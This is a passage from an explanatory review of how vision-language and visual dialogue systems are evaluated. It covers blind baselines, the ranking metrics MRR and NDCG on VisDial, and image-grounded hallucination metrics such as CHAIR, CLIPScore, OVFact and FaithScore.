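But if three models guessed at random and independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). B-Clean would delete all of those questions even if the text contained no clues. It actually deleted 75%, so the text probably did contain some clues, but many of the deleted questions may have been good.

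The filter also keeps questions that a model guesses wrong from the text alone. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This could happen if the model still relied on its misleading guesses when it had the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute, and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

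Asking each question several times would help separate lucky guesses from questions that can be answered consistently without the video. In the blind test by Guo and colleagues, the model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three. Removing every task it passed at least once would shrink the test by 13%, while removing only those it passed every time would shrink it by less than 1%. When one task asked on which side of a player a hockey puck passed, the blind model correctly answered left, while the model with the video got it wrong three times.

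As another safeguard, Brown and colleagues compared their filter with removing the same number of questions at random. The filter deleted 54% of VSI-Bench, targeting questions whose answers were easy to predict from the answer statistics. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B then scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without, so its gain from video rose from 12.4 to 16.7. Random removal left that gain at 12.4 on average. The improvement therefore came from the choice of questions, although it was small for most of the other models they tested.

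### Could ignore the image, or does ignore it?

A high blind score exposes a weakness in the test, but it doesn't prove that a system with access to the image ignores it. Suppose a blind system answers 60% of questions correctly and a sighted one answers 80%. That 20-point gain could mean that the sighted system uses the image only for the extra 20% of questions, or that it checks the image every time and happens to agree with the blind system's guesses on the other 60%.

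Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this distinction on a text-only task in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On one well-known dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both.

They then took examples that were easy to solve by such shortcuts and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox through a green field, and in the new one, the ox carries her across the Sahara. If the full model had relied on the hypothesis alone, it would have kept its old answer. Instead, it gave the new correct label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight types of change. For the eighth, from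 "neither" to "supports", it did so only 42% of the time. So the model mostly used the premise, even on examples it could have solved without it.

The same can be true of images. Ye and colleagues trained a small multimodal model on geometry problems, replacing every diagram with a grey rectangle. When they tested it with the real diagrams, its accuracy was 12.5 points higher than before training, about half the improvement of a model trained with the diagrams. Without any image at test time, the improvement was only 3.2 points, so the model needed the diagrams to use most of what it had learned.

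Asadi and colleagues likewise say they do not claim that models never use images. The uncertainty is even greater for single replies. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels individual replies as probably ungrounded by comparing a model's responses with and without the image, but it treats the label only as a proxy. A model that answers "no pets" both times may have guessed twice, or it may have used the image when it had one and detected no pets.

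A low blind score can mislead too. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes datasets built with trivial patterns that are visible only in the full input. A model given the full input could use the pattern to score perfectly, while a model given only part of it failed. In a video dataset, for example, the clips whose answer is "no" might all come from one dimly lit house. A system that learned to say "no" whenever the picture was dark would score far above a blind baseline, but the baseline could not reveal this shortcut because it never receives the picture.

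## Is it better to have the system rank candidate answers?

When Das and colleagues built VisDial, they decided against BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE because Liu and colleagues had found that such scores agree poorly with human ratings of chatbots. Instead, they had each system rank 100 candidate answers. One candidate was the answer the person in the original chat had typed, and a system scored better the higher it ranked this answer.

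The other 99 candidates came from elsewhere in VisDial. Das and colleagues took the answers to the 50 most similar questions asked about other photos, added the 30 most popular answers in the dataset, such as "yes", "no", "2" and "white", and filled the remaining places with answers to random questions. A question about the colour of a cup would therefore usually come with several colours to choose from.

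Ranking works with both main types of dialogue model. A discriminative model learns only to score the answers on a list. A generative model writes its own replies word by word, but it can also rank the candidates by the probability it assigns to each.

### Mean rank, recall, MRR and NDCG

Let rᵢ be the rank of the human answer to question i, and N the number of questions. Das and colleagues used three scores:

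mean rank = (r₁ + … + r_N) / N

recall at k = share of questions for which rᵢ ≤ k

mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = (1/r₁ + … + 1/r_N) / N

A good system has a low mean rank and high recall and MRR. These metrics can order two systems differently. Suppose system X places the human answer first for three questions and 37th for a fourth, while system Y places it fourth every time. Y has the better mean rank (4 against 10), but X has the better MRR (0.76 against 0.25).

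All three scores treat one person's answer as the only correct one, even if the list contains both "yeah" and "yes". For the first Visual Dialog Challenge, in 2018, VisDial's developers therefore had four people mark every candidate as correct or incorrect. A candidate's relevance is the share of people who marked it correct. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) adds up the relevance of the top K candidates, giving less weight to lower ranks:

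DCG = rel₁/log₂2 + rel₂/log₂3 + … + rel_K/log₂(K + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the candidate at rank i, and K is the number of candidates that at least one person marked correct.

An invented example with five candidates shows how one system can win on MRR and another on NDCG. The question is whether the man in a photo has a dog with him, and the person in the chat typed "yes, a small brown one". Two of the four annotators were unsure about the colour and marked this answer incorrect.

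| Candidate | Relevance | Rank in system A | Rank in system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, a small brown one (human answer) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| yes he does | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| no | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| there are no pets | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The best possible DCG is 1 + 0.63 + 0.25 = 1.88, which system B reaches, so its NDCG is 1. System A has a DCG of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, so its NDCG is 1/1.88 = 0.53. But A has a reciprocal rank of 1 and B only 1/3. MRR doesn't penalize A for a second choice that contradicts its first.

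No ordering of these candidates gets a perfect score on both metrics. A system that ranks the human answer first can reach an NDCG of at most 0.87.

*Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) uses a similar case to argue for NDCG. Like the people who ranked candidates, a system can pick up the answerer's style from the history. If the answerer writes long answers, the system can raise its MRR by ranking a correct "yes" lower.

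### A blind model with a good mean rank

Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, built a model that ignored both the image and the dialogue history, and its mean rank came close to the best published result. The model represents each question and each answer as 300 numbers by averaging standard vectors for its words. It then uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, to find one linear transformation for questions and another for answers that make questions correlate as strongly as possible with their own answers. It ranks the candidates by comparing each transformed answer with the transformed question. The model has about 180,000 parameters and trains in two seconds.

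The table compares it with generative neural networks and two simple baselines on version 0.9 of VisDial.

| Model | What it used | Mean rank | Recall at 1 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCIAE | Question, history, image | 14.23 | 44.4% | 0.547 |
| HREA | Question, history, image | 16.79 | 42.3% | 0.524 |
| LF | Question | 17.89 | 39.8% | 0.505 |
| Nearest neighbours | Question | 18.93 | 35.9% | 0.457 |
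| Answer popularity | Candidates only | 26.50 | 23.6% | 0.374 |
| Correlation model | Question | 16.21 | 16.9% | 0.304 |

The correlation model has a better mean rank than HREA, which received all the inputs, but it puts the human answer first less than half as often. Like system Y above, it is seldom exactly right but also seldom very far off. The published recall figures imply that when the human answer fell outside the top ten, its average rank was about 44 for HCIAE and about 33 for the correlation model.

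Massiceti and colleagues argued that the low recall was partly caused by the test itself. They looked at the answers their model had ranked first on questions where it had ranked the human answer badly. In one example, a person asked whether any passengers were visible had written "Not really", but the model ranked that answer 48th and "No" first.

Another of their examples is less convincing. Asked about the colour of a bear, a person had answered "Floral white", and the model ranked "White and brown" first. This is a sensible answer for a bear, but the model had no way to determine whether it was true of this one.

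The same problem affects their statistical evidence. They split each list of candidates into those that correlated strongly with the question and those that did not. The human answer was in the strong group for 87% of questions, and they treated the answers in that group as practically interchangeable. But "yes" and "no" both fit a yes/no question, even though only one can be right.

### The reply from VisDial's authors

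Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, accused their critics of cherry-picking mean rank. On mean reciprocal rank, the critics' correlation model did worse than a baseline that ranked answers by popularity without reading the question. Das, Parikh and Batra were right that a model with these scores was not close to the best.

They also pointed out that the original VisDial paper had already tested question-only models and found them only slightly worse than full ones. This is true, but it strengthens the case against the ranking test. A generative memory network had an MRR of 0.512 without the photo and 0.526 with it. A discriminative model that read only the question reached 0.551, higher than any generative model that also had the photo and the history. Training on the candidate lists helped more than seeing the picture. Das and colleagues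 themselves wrote that discriminative models can exploit biases in how the lists are made, and that it is debatable whether this counts as progress.

The two sides also disagreed about the new relevance labels. Massiceti and colleagues had objected that NDCG turned visual dialogue into a classification task, for which a model needs the candidate lists during training. Das, Parikh and Batra replied that generative models do not see the lists during training, and that one of theirs beat its discriminative counterpart on NDCG, 0.537 to 0.496. They conceded that VisDial probably has many biases. They thought the best test would be to have people talk with a system to get something done, though this is expensive.

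In a later appendix, Massiceti and colleagues reported an NDCG of 0.350 for their model, compared with 0.512 for a basic network that used the image and history. They maintained that a low ranking score need not mean poor answers. That defence is fair for MRR, which counts only one answer as correct, but weaker for NDCG, which gives credit for every candidate the annotators accepted.

### Training for NDCG

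A stronger blind model soon showed how much of either score a model can earn from text alone. In *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog*, Murahari, Batra and colleagues trained the language model BERT on VisDial's dialogues without the photos, then trained several versions of a related model with the photos.

| Version | NDCG | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| Text-only weights, then trained with photos | 0.612 | 0.668 |
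| Trained first on other image–text data, then on VisDial | 0.648 | 0.690 |
| The same, then trained on relevance labels | 0.751 | 0.521 |

The second row is the closest to a controlled comparison, and in it adding the photos raised NDCG by 0.040 and MRR by 0.027. Training on the relevance labels then raised NDCG by 0.103, more than all the gains from vision in the table, but MRR fell sharply.

Murahari and colleagues found that the last version often chose safe answers. When asked the colour of a chair in shadow, the model chose "I cannot tell", although the person in the chat had said "black". It gave much the same answer when asked whether a dog looked happy. Several annotators can all accept an answer like this, while they may disagree about "black".

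"I cannot tell" may well be an accurate answer to the question about the chair. But a system can also learn which kinds of question usually make that answer acceptable, without checking whether this photo is unclear. A higher NDCG could therefore come from judging the photo correctly or from learning which questions tend to allow that answer.

Other researchers found the same conflict. *Efficient Attention Mechanism for Visual Dialog that can Handle All the Interactions* (2019) reports that one model reached its best MRR and its best NDCG at different points in training. Schwartz (2021), in *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog*, combined models that scored well on MRR with models that scored well on NDCG.

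### Back to overlap scores in 2020

In *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue*, Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) proposed letting systems write their own answers again. They would score each answer against a set of valid answers instead of one, using CIDEr, METEOR and measures based on word vectors.

They argued in part that the relevance labels were unreliable. They found that no annotator had accepted the answer from the original chat for 20.69% of the annotated validation questions, and that no candidate had every annotator's approval for 18.15%. The first figure is uncertain, since Murahari and colleagues put only about 10% of the original answers below a relevance of 0.2. Even if the correct figure is 10%, MRR would often reward a system for choosing an answer that every annotator had rejected.

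Massiceti and colleagues built each reference set from the original answer and every candidate that at least one annotator had accepted, which gave about 13 references per question. But fewer than 1% of VisDial's questions had labels, and they estimated that labelling the rest would cost over $500,000. For the unlabelled questions, they trained a correlation model on the labelled data and used it to select the candidates most similar to the original answer, about seven per question.

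They then showed workers the photo, the question and a reference set, and asked them to remove any answers that were not feasible. The workers kept 81% of the answers in the human-labelled sets and 71% of those in the automatic ones. The lower figure is unsurprising, because the correlation model that chose the automatic answers used only text.

The new scores changed which system came first:

| Model | METEOR, human-labelled sets | METEOR, automatic sets |
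|---|---|---|
| Correlation model (blind) | 0.271 | 0.186 |
| HREA | 0.481 | 0.371 |
| RvA | 0.533 | 0.403 |
| HCIAE | 0.676 | 0.514 |
| HREA with beam search | 0.715 | 0.527 |

Massiceti and colleagues report that RvA led on every ranking score, but HCIAE wrote answers that matched the references better. This reversal is hard to check because they list HCIAE's ranking results only for the older version of VisDial. RvA and HREA show a clearer reversal on the newer version. RvA has the higher MRR (0.483 to 0.456) and NDCG (0.557 to 0.519), but HREA with beam search has a much higher METEOR score.

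Researchers have continued to use overlap scores on VisDial. *Context-Aware Multi-Turn Visual-Textual Reasoning in LVLMs* (2025), for example, reports CIDEr for it.

### Does the blind model's low METEOR score show that vision matters?

On the human-labelled sets, the blind model's METEOR score is 0.27, while the models that see the photo score between 0.48 and 0.71. This gap suggests, but may not prove, that this evaluation, unlike mean rank, can distinguish systems that see the photo from those that don't.

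But the models also differ in how they produce an answer. The neural networks compose a reply word by word, while the correlation model reuses an answer that a person gave about a different photo. It finds the 100 training questions most similar to the new one, collects their answers, and picks one at random, with better-correlated answers more likely to be picked.

Drawing at random is a poor way to guess. Suppose 40% of similar questions have the answer "white" and six other colours account for 10% each. A blind system that always answers "white" will be right 40% of the time. One that draws a colour in these proportions will be right only 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 22% of the time, although both use the same information.

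HREA's two scores show how much the method of choosing words can matter. Beam search tracks several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one it finds. It raised HREA's METEOR score by 0.23 without changing the network's training or inputs, which is more than the 0.21 gap between the blind model and HREA without beam search. On CIDEr computed from single words, that gap is much narrower, at 0.072 to 0.088.

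The models also differ in other ways. For instance, HREA uses the dialogue history, unlike the correlation model. Isolating the effect of visual input would require a version of the same network that runs without it but generates answers in the same way.

### Choosing an answer and giving one

Ranking removes one fault of overlap scores, because a system that doesn't write its own answer can't be penalized for its wording. Relevance labels also give it credit for choosing an answer worded differently from the original. But a system that can't see the image or video can still guess well, and a good ranking doesn't show what answer the system would have written.

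Candidate lists can even make guessing easier. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer options of MMMU-Pro, without the images or questions. It picked the right option 51% of the time on held-out items, compared with 10% by chance. Incorrect options evidently tend to differ from correct ones in ways a model can learn.

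In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on several sets of video questions, with and without the video and the answer options. The last column gives a range because two model judges scored the free-form answers.

| Test | Chance | Options, no video | Options and video | Video, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 22.6–30.2 |
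| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 54.0–63.2 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 56.0–63.8 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 64.5–65.6 |

Accuracy drops sharply when the model has to answer in its own words, partly because the marking is strict. When another language model matched each free answer to the closest option, accuracy on EgoSchema recovered to 73.9%. On LVBench it reached only 67.7%, still 16 points below the score with options. The options therefore seem to supply some answers that the model would not have given without them.

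A ranking of 100 candidates has the same limitation. Suppose a generative model would say "there are three dogs" half the time, but that answer isn't on the list. The model gives "yes" a probability of 2% and every other candidate less. If "yes" is the human answer, the model gets a perfect score for a reply it would give only 2% of the time.

Even with two options, a model's accuracy can depend on how it has to answer. Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, asked small models whether particular objects were in a photo. They took each model's answer either from its scores for the words "yes" and "no" or from its scores for the letters A and B, which stood for the same answers. SmolVLM-256M's accuracy fell from 71.8% with words to 51.6% with letters. Asked whether there was a couch in a photo without one, it wrote "No." but chose the letter for "yes" with 88% confidence. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-3B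 scored about the same either way (85.2% and 87.0%), so the problem may be minor in more capable models.

Some failures appear only when a system writes its own answers. Massiceti and colleagues tried online demonstrations of two visual dialogue systems with a photo of a man and a woman in front of a mural. One system answered "About 2 years old" when asked how old the baby was, and "Three" when asked how many cows there were. VisDial's test would rarely reveal this problem, because its questions come from chats with someone who could see the photo and would have said there was no baby.

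## Which metrics check the reply against the image?

If a system gives the age of a baby that isn't in the photo, an overlap metric or a ranking test can detect the mistake only through the references or the relevance labels. Several other metrics take the image, or a list of its contents, as input. Some check for objects that the text mentions but the image lacks, some measure how well the whole text fits the image, and others split the text into small claims and check each one. Another approach has the system mark the part of the image or video that supports its answer.

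These metrics measure visual accuracy more directly than overlap scores do, though a lucky guess still passes. Researchers designed most of them for captions, which describe a photo in a full sentence rather than answer a question.

### Counting objects that are not there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which has two versions:

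CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both. The program looks for words that name the 80 kinds of object COCO's annotators labelled. It makes each word singular and uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in the photo's labels or in any of its reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the annotators labelled only dining tables, while people also write "table" for a coffee table, and because captions often leave out things in the photo.

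In one example, a woman is talking on a phone. One model's caption adds that she is sitting on a bench, which isn't there. One of the three objects the caption mentions (a person, a phone and a bench) is wrong, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which has a CHAIRᵢ of 0. The caption with the bench scores 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scores 0.54.

Rohrbach and colleagues then compared two ways of training the same captioning models. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word of a human caption. The alternative rewards the model directly for a high CIDEr score.

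| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained for CIDEr | CHAIRₛ, ordinary training | CHAIRₛ, trained for CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 0.908 | 0.930 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 0.958 | 1.039 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 1.020 | 1.067 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 1.076 | 1.172 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 1.137 | 1.206 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

With ordinary training, CIDEr and CHAIRₛ rank these five models in the same order. Training the models to maximise CIDEr raised all five CIDEr scores, but three of the models then hallucinated more often. TopDown's captions mentioned absent objects about 60% more often, while its CIDEr score rose by 9%. So an overlap metric can be a fair guide to hallucination until developers train models to maximise it.

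To find where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the next word of a caption from the earlier words, and an image model to predict objects from the photo alone. For a photo of a plate of broccoli, one captioning model wrongly mentioned a fork, which the language model also predicted but the image model did not. In one set of closely related models, those that hallucinated more made errors that better matched the language model's predictions. This is some evidence that models that hallucinate more depend less on the image.

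Adding CHAIR to CIDEr only slightly improves agreement with human ratings. People rated captions from five models for 500 photos, and CIDEr's average correlation with their ratings was 0.28. Adding 1 − CHAIRᵢ to the CIDEr score raised the correlation to 0.32.

Researchers still use CHAIR in 2026, now with longer texts. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) applies it to what models wrote when asked to describe 500 COCO photos in detail. A model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, so *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) also reports the length of the descriptions and how many of the objects in the photo they mention.

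CHAIR also makes errors because it matches words without accounting for their context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls the empty park in a photo a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It also misses the error when a caption describes two people but the photo shows one, because it checks only whether the photo contains a person.

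### Beyond COCO's 80 objects

Madhyastha and Wang designed VIFIDEL to avoid exact word matching. It takes a list of objects in the image, from annotators or a detector, and represents each object label and each content word of the caption as a vector. Labels and words with similar meanings are close together. VIFIDEL then computes the smallest total distance needed to move the labels onto the words, and a smaller distance gives a higher score. If reference captions are available, it can use them to give more weight to objects that people often mention.

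On pairs of machine-written captions for the same photo, VIFIDEL without references agreed with people's choices 69% of the time, compared with 66% for CIDEr with five references. But Vedantam and colleagues collected those choices from people who saw a reference sentence and not the photo, so the choices don't directly measure visual accuracy. VIFIDEL as tested also uses only the names and frequencies of objects, so it can't check the colour of a cup or who is holding it.

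Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025), in *OVFact*, check objects of any kind, along with attributes such as colour. A language model lists the things a caption mentions, for example "red blanket". A detector and a second program, which divides the image into labelled regions, then search the image for each one:

precision = things found in the image / things mentioned in the caption

For recall, OVFact takes each thing known to be in the image, finds the most similar thing in the caption, and averages these similarities. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a caption with almost no content can't score well.

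In a comparison of captions from four models, OVFact's precision agreed with human judgements 72.1% of the time. ALOHa, an earlier successor to CHAIR, agreed 48.6% of the time, although it had human references and OVFact did not. ALOHa pairs each object in the caption with a separate object from a list. When the list is incomplete, it can pair unrelated objects, and in one case it matched "sunglasses" with "cell phone".

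OVFact's own tools also miss many things that are in the image. Wysoczańska and colleagues tested them on 100 photos from each of two datasets, using careful descriptions written by people. The tools found 72% of the things named in the descriptions for one dataset and 79% for the other. A perfectly accurate caption could therefore lose more than a fifth of its precision score because the detector failed.

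### One score for the whole text

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, dispense with lists of objects. They use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a vector v and a text into a vector c. Its training pulled the vectors of each image and its own caption together and pushed mismatched pairs apart. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

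The cosines in practice range from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale to about 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. A second version, RefCLIPScore, takes the harmonic mean of this score and the caption's highest cosine with any reference. If the closest reference has a cosine of 0.90, RefCLIPScore is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82.

The table gives the agreement with human ratings of single captions in three datasets, measured by variants of Kendall's tau.

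| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| CIDEr | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SPICE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

CLIPScore beats the overlap metrics on all three without using a reference. It also did well at scoring the descriptions that accompany images on Twitter, a task close to helping people who can't see a picture. Its tau was 0.48 on 2,800 ratings, although the raters were sighted.

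Hessel and colleagues also tested how often metrics detect a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", by scoring the true caption above the altered one. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image, did so 87.2% of the time. CIDEr, which compares it with human captions, did so 82.5% of the time with one reference caption and 90.6% with four. For this kind of error, comparing the caption with four human captions therefore worked better than comparing it with the image. RefCLIPScore, which uses both, reached 92.6%.

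That test doesn't cover negation, counting or word order, and CLIP's training gives reasons to expect trouble with all three. During training, CLIP only has to match a photo with its own caption rather than those of other photos. The words "dog", "man" and "beach" are usually enough for that, so CLIP gains little from learning whether the dog is chasing the man or the man is chasing the dog. Exact numbers rarely matter either. Captions also seldom mention what a photo lacks, so a caption with the word "dog" nearly always comes with a picture of one. CLIP may therefore score "there is no dog" much like "there is a dog".

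CLIPScore also can't check facts that the picture doesn't show. For captions of news photos, it agreed with people's choices 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, because the captions depended on names and events. In video dialogue, it has a similar problem with questions about sound. CLIPScore takes one still image, so an evaluator would have to score frames separately, and no single frame shows the order of events.

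### Checking one claim at a time

A score for the whole text can't tell a developer which part of it is false. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, therefore break an answer into claims:

1. ChatGPT separates the parts of the answer that describe the image from opinions, explanations and general knowledge.
2. ChatGPT splits the descriptive parts into atomic facts, each about one object, colour, count, relation or other property.
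3. A model with access to the image decides whether it supports each fact.

With equal weights, the score is

FaithScore = supported facts / all facts

"A man in a red hat is holding two cups" might yield five facts: there is a man, there is a hat, the hat is red, there are two cups, and the man is holding them. If the hat in the image is blue, the score is 4/5.

Jing and colleagues tested the metric on about 180 answers from two models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The questions called for detailed descriptions, conversational answers or more complex reasoning. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and the human ratings.

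| Metric | Tau |
|---|---|
| METEOR | −0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.05 |
| CLIPScore | 0.12 |
| CHAIR | 0.15 |
| SPICE | 0.25 |
| FaithScore | 0.48 |

CLIPScore agrees with human ratings far less here than it does on captions, so results for captions may not carry over to answers. The comparison also favours FaithScore, because the annotators followed the same three steps as the metric, usually starting from facts that ChatGPT had already extracted. They then rated each answer only by its share of false facts, giving 5 if none were false, 4 if fewer than a third were, and so on down to 1 if all were. FaithScore estimates the same share, while METEOR is also affected by omissions and wording. Raters who judged the answers' overall quality might have agreed less with FaithScore and more with METEOR.

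Each step is fairly reliable on its own. ChatGPT identified the descriptive parts correctly 91% of the time, and the best image-checking model judged 85% of the facts correctly. But errors add up in long answers. If the checker wrongly rejects 15% of true facts, independently of one another, an answer with ten true facts has an 80% chance of having at least one rejected. Averages over many answers are more reliable, provided the checker makes similar errors for every system.

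Like CHAIR, FaithScore doesn't penalise an answer for leaving things out. InstructBLIP's score fell from 0.895 for answers that mentioned one object to 0.662 for answers that mentioned ten. A system could raise its score by giving shorter answers, so Jing and colleagues recommend reporting answer length as well.

### Pointing to the evidence

Evaluators can also make a system show where its answer comes from. The organisers of the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge scored each system's time spans by intersection over union (IoU), the time shared with the human spans divided by the total time covered by either. People could mark several spans for one answer, so Hori and colleagues used two versions. IoU-1 finds the system's best match for each human span and averages the results. IoU-2 combines all the human spans and all the system's spans before comparing the two sets. Suppose a person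 marks seconds 0–10 and 20–30, and the system marks 0–30. Each human span covers a third of the system's span, so IoU-1 is 0.33. The two sets share 20 of the 30 seconds, so IoU-2 is 0.67. The two scores were close in the challenge because most answers had a single human span.

Six of the eight systems with human ratings also have IoU scores:

| System | IoU-1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Team 5 (2) | 0.479 | 3.569 |
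| Team 3 (4) | 0.505 | 3.300 |
| Team 3 (2) | 0.516 | 3.262 |
| Team 1 (2) | 0.362 | 2.990 |
| Team 1 (1) | 0.360 | 2.962 |
| Baseline | 0.361 | 2.851 |

IoU-1 separates the better three systems from the worse three, but it ranks the better three in reverse order. Among the worse three, whose IoU scores are almost identical, it orders two of the three pairs correctly. Its tau with the ratings is 7/15, or about 0.47. CIDEr, which uses no video, ranks all six systems in the same order as the raters. Team 3's second system was the best at finding the evidence, but raters scored its answers 0.3 points below Team 5's.

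Team 3's time spans came from a separate network, so this doesn't mean that Team 5's system made less use of the video. The baseline's spans were more closely tied to its answers. As it wrote each word, the network gave some moments of the video more weight than others, and the organisers took the average position of those weights, plus or minus a multiple of their spread, as the evidence. That method scored only 0.361, but this may only be because it was a crude way to find which moments the network used.

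For still images, the evidence is a box, and IoU divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 50 pixels to the right of the other, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000 together, so their IoU is 0.33.

*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tests whether models can check sentences against images. Given an image and a sentence about it, a model must explain what is wrong with the sentence and draw a box around the part of the image that shows the error. The test set has 5,606 sentences. The table gives the share of boxes that reach each of three IoU levels, and a score out of 100 for the explanations.

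| Model | IoU ≥ 0.3 | IoU ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.7 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 62 |
| Model trained on GAVEL | 42.6% | 30.2% | 18.4% | 58 |

GPT-5 gave the best explanations, but about two thirds of its boxes failed even the loosest threshold, which the two boxes in the example above would pass. GPT-5 also graded the explanations, including its own, so its lead may be inflated. The model trained on GAVEL drew much better boxes than GPT-5 but explained the errors less well. Describing an error and locating it seem to be partly separate skills, and newer models may be better at both.

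### "Is he wearing a hat?" "No."

Dialogue replies are often much shorter than any of these texts. For example, if a user asks "Is he wearing a hat?" and the system replies "No," the reply is true only if the man in the photo is bareheaded.

CHAIR finds no object in "No.", so it reports no hallucination for either photo. It can do worse on a fuller answer, because it scores direct denials backwards. COCO's list includes ties, though not hats, so CHAIR matches the word "tie" in the reply "He is not wearing a tie". If the man has no tie, the reply is true, but CHAIR counts a hallucination. If he has one, the reply is false, but CHAIR counts none.

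CLIPScore doesn't take the question as input, so for a given image, a reply gets the same score whatever the question was. "No." is a true answer to one of "Is he wearing a hat?" and "Is he bareheaded?" and a false answer to the other, but CLIPScore gives it the same score for both. Replacing CLIP with a better model wouldn't solve this if the metric still left out the question.

FaithScore has the same gap. Its first step gives ChatGPT the answer without the question, and "No." on its own contains no facts to check, so the score is 0/0.

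An evaluator could first rewrite the question and reply as one statement, such as "The man is not wearing a hat". This requires working out who "he" is. If the photo shows two men, the earlier conversation may settle which one is meant, but a mistake would make the metric check the wrong man. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) found that claim checking in text-only dialogue detected contradictions much better when it used the conversation so far. VISTA doesn't check images, but its label for replies that decline to answer would suit the "I can't tell" answers in VisDial.

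The rewritten statement is still a claim that something is absent. The simplest way to check it is to search for a hat on the man's head and accept the reply if the detector finds none. But this check would accept a false "no" whenever the detector missed a hat. OVFact's tools missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the things people had described, and small or partly hidden objects are especially hard for them to detect. Detector errors that lower a talkative captioning model's score would therefore raise the score of a dialogue system that tends to say no.

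Asking a system to draw a box around its evidence doesn't settle the matter either. The correct box for "No" is around the man's head, but a system that overlooked the hat might draw the same box. If the question is whether there is a dog anywhere in the photo, no single part of the photo shows that there isn't.

### A test on whole conversations

CHAIR, VIFIDEL, CLIPScore and OVFact were validated on captions, and GAVEL also consists of single sentences. FaithScore's test included conversational questions, but each answer stood alone. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics on conversations with many turns.

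In this set-up, GPT-4o plays a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. It has a list of what is in the photo and asks another model questions about the photo, some of which assume something false. In one conversation, it asked about the colour of the cat on the desk, and LLaVA-1.5 replied that the cat was black, although there was no cat. Crowd workers marked every hallucinated phrase in the replies.

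Li and colleagues also built their own metric. A language model converts all the replies in a conversation into a scene graph, in which objects are points and relations are links between them. The metric compares this graph with one made from the photo's annotations and adds up the penalties for removing everything the annotations don't support. If a model invents a dog next to a man, the metric removes the dog and its link to the man.

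The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and the number of hallucinations that people marked, using 50 images per model. The metric in the middle column counts the absent objects without dividing by the number of objects mentioned.

| Model | CHAIRᵢ | Absent objects (count) | Scene-graph metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
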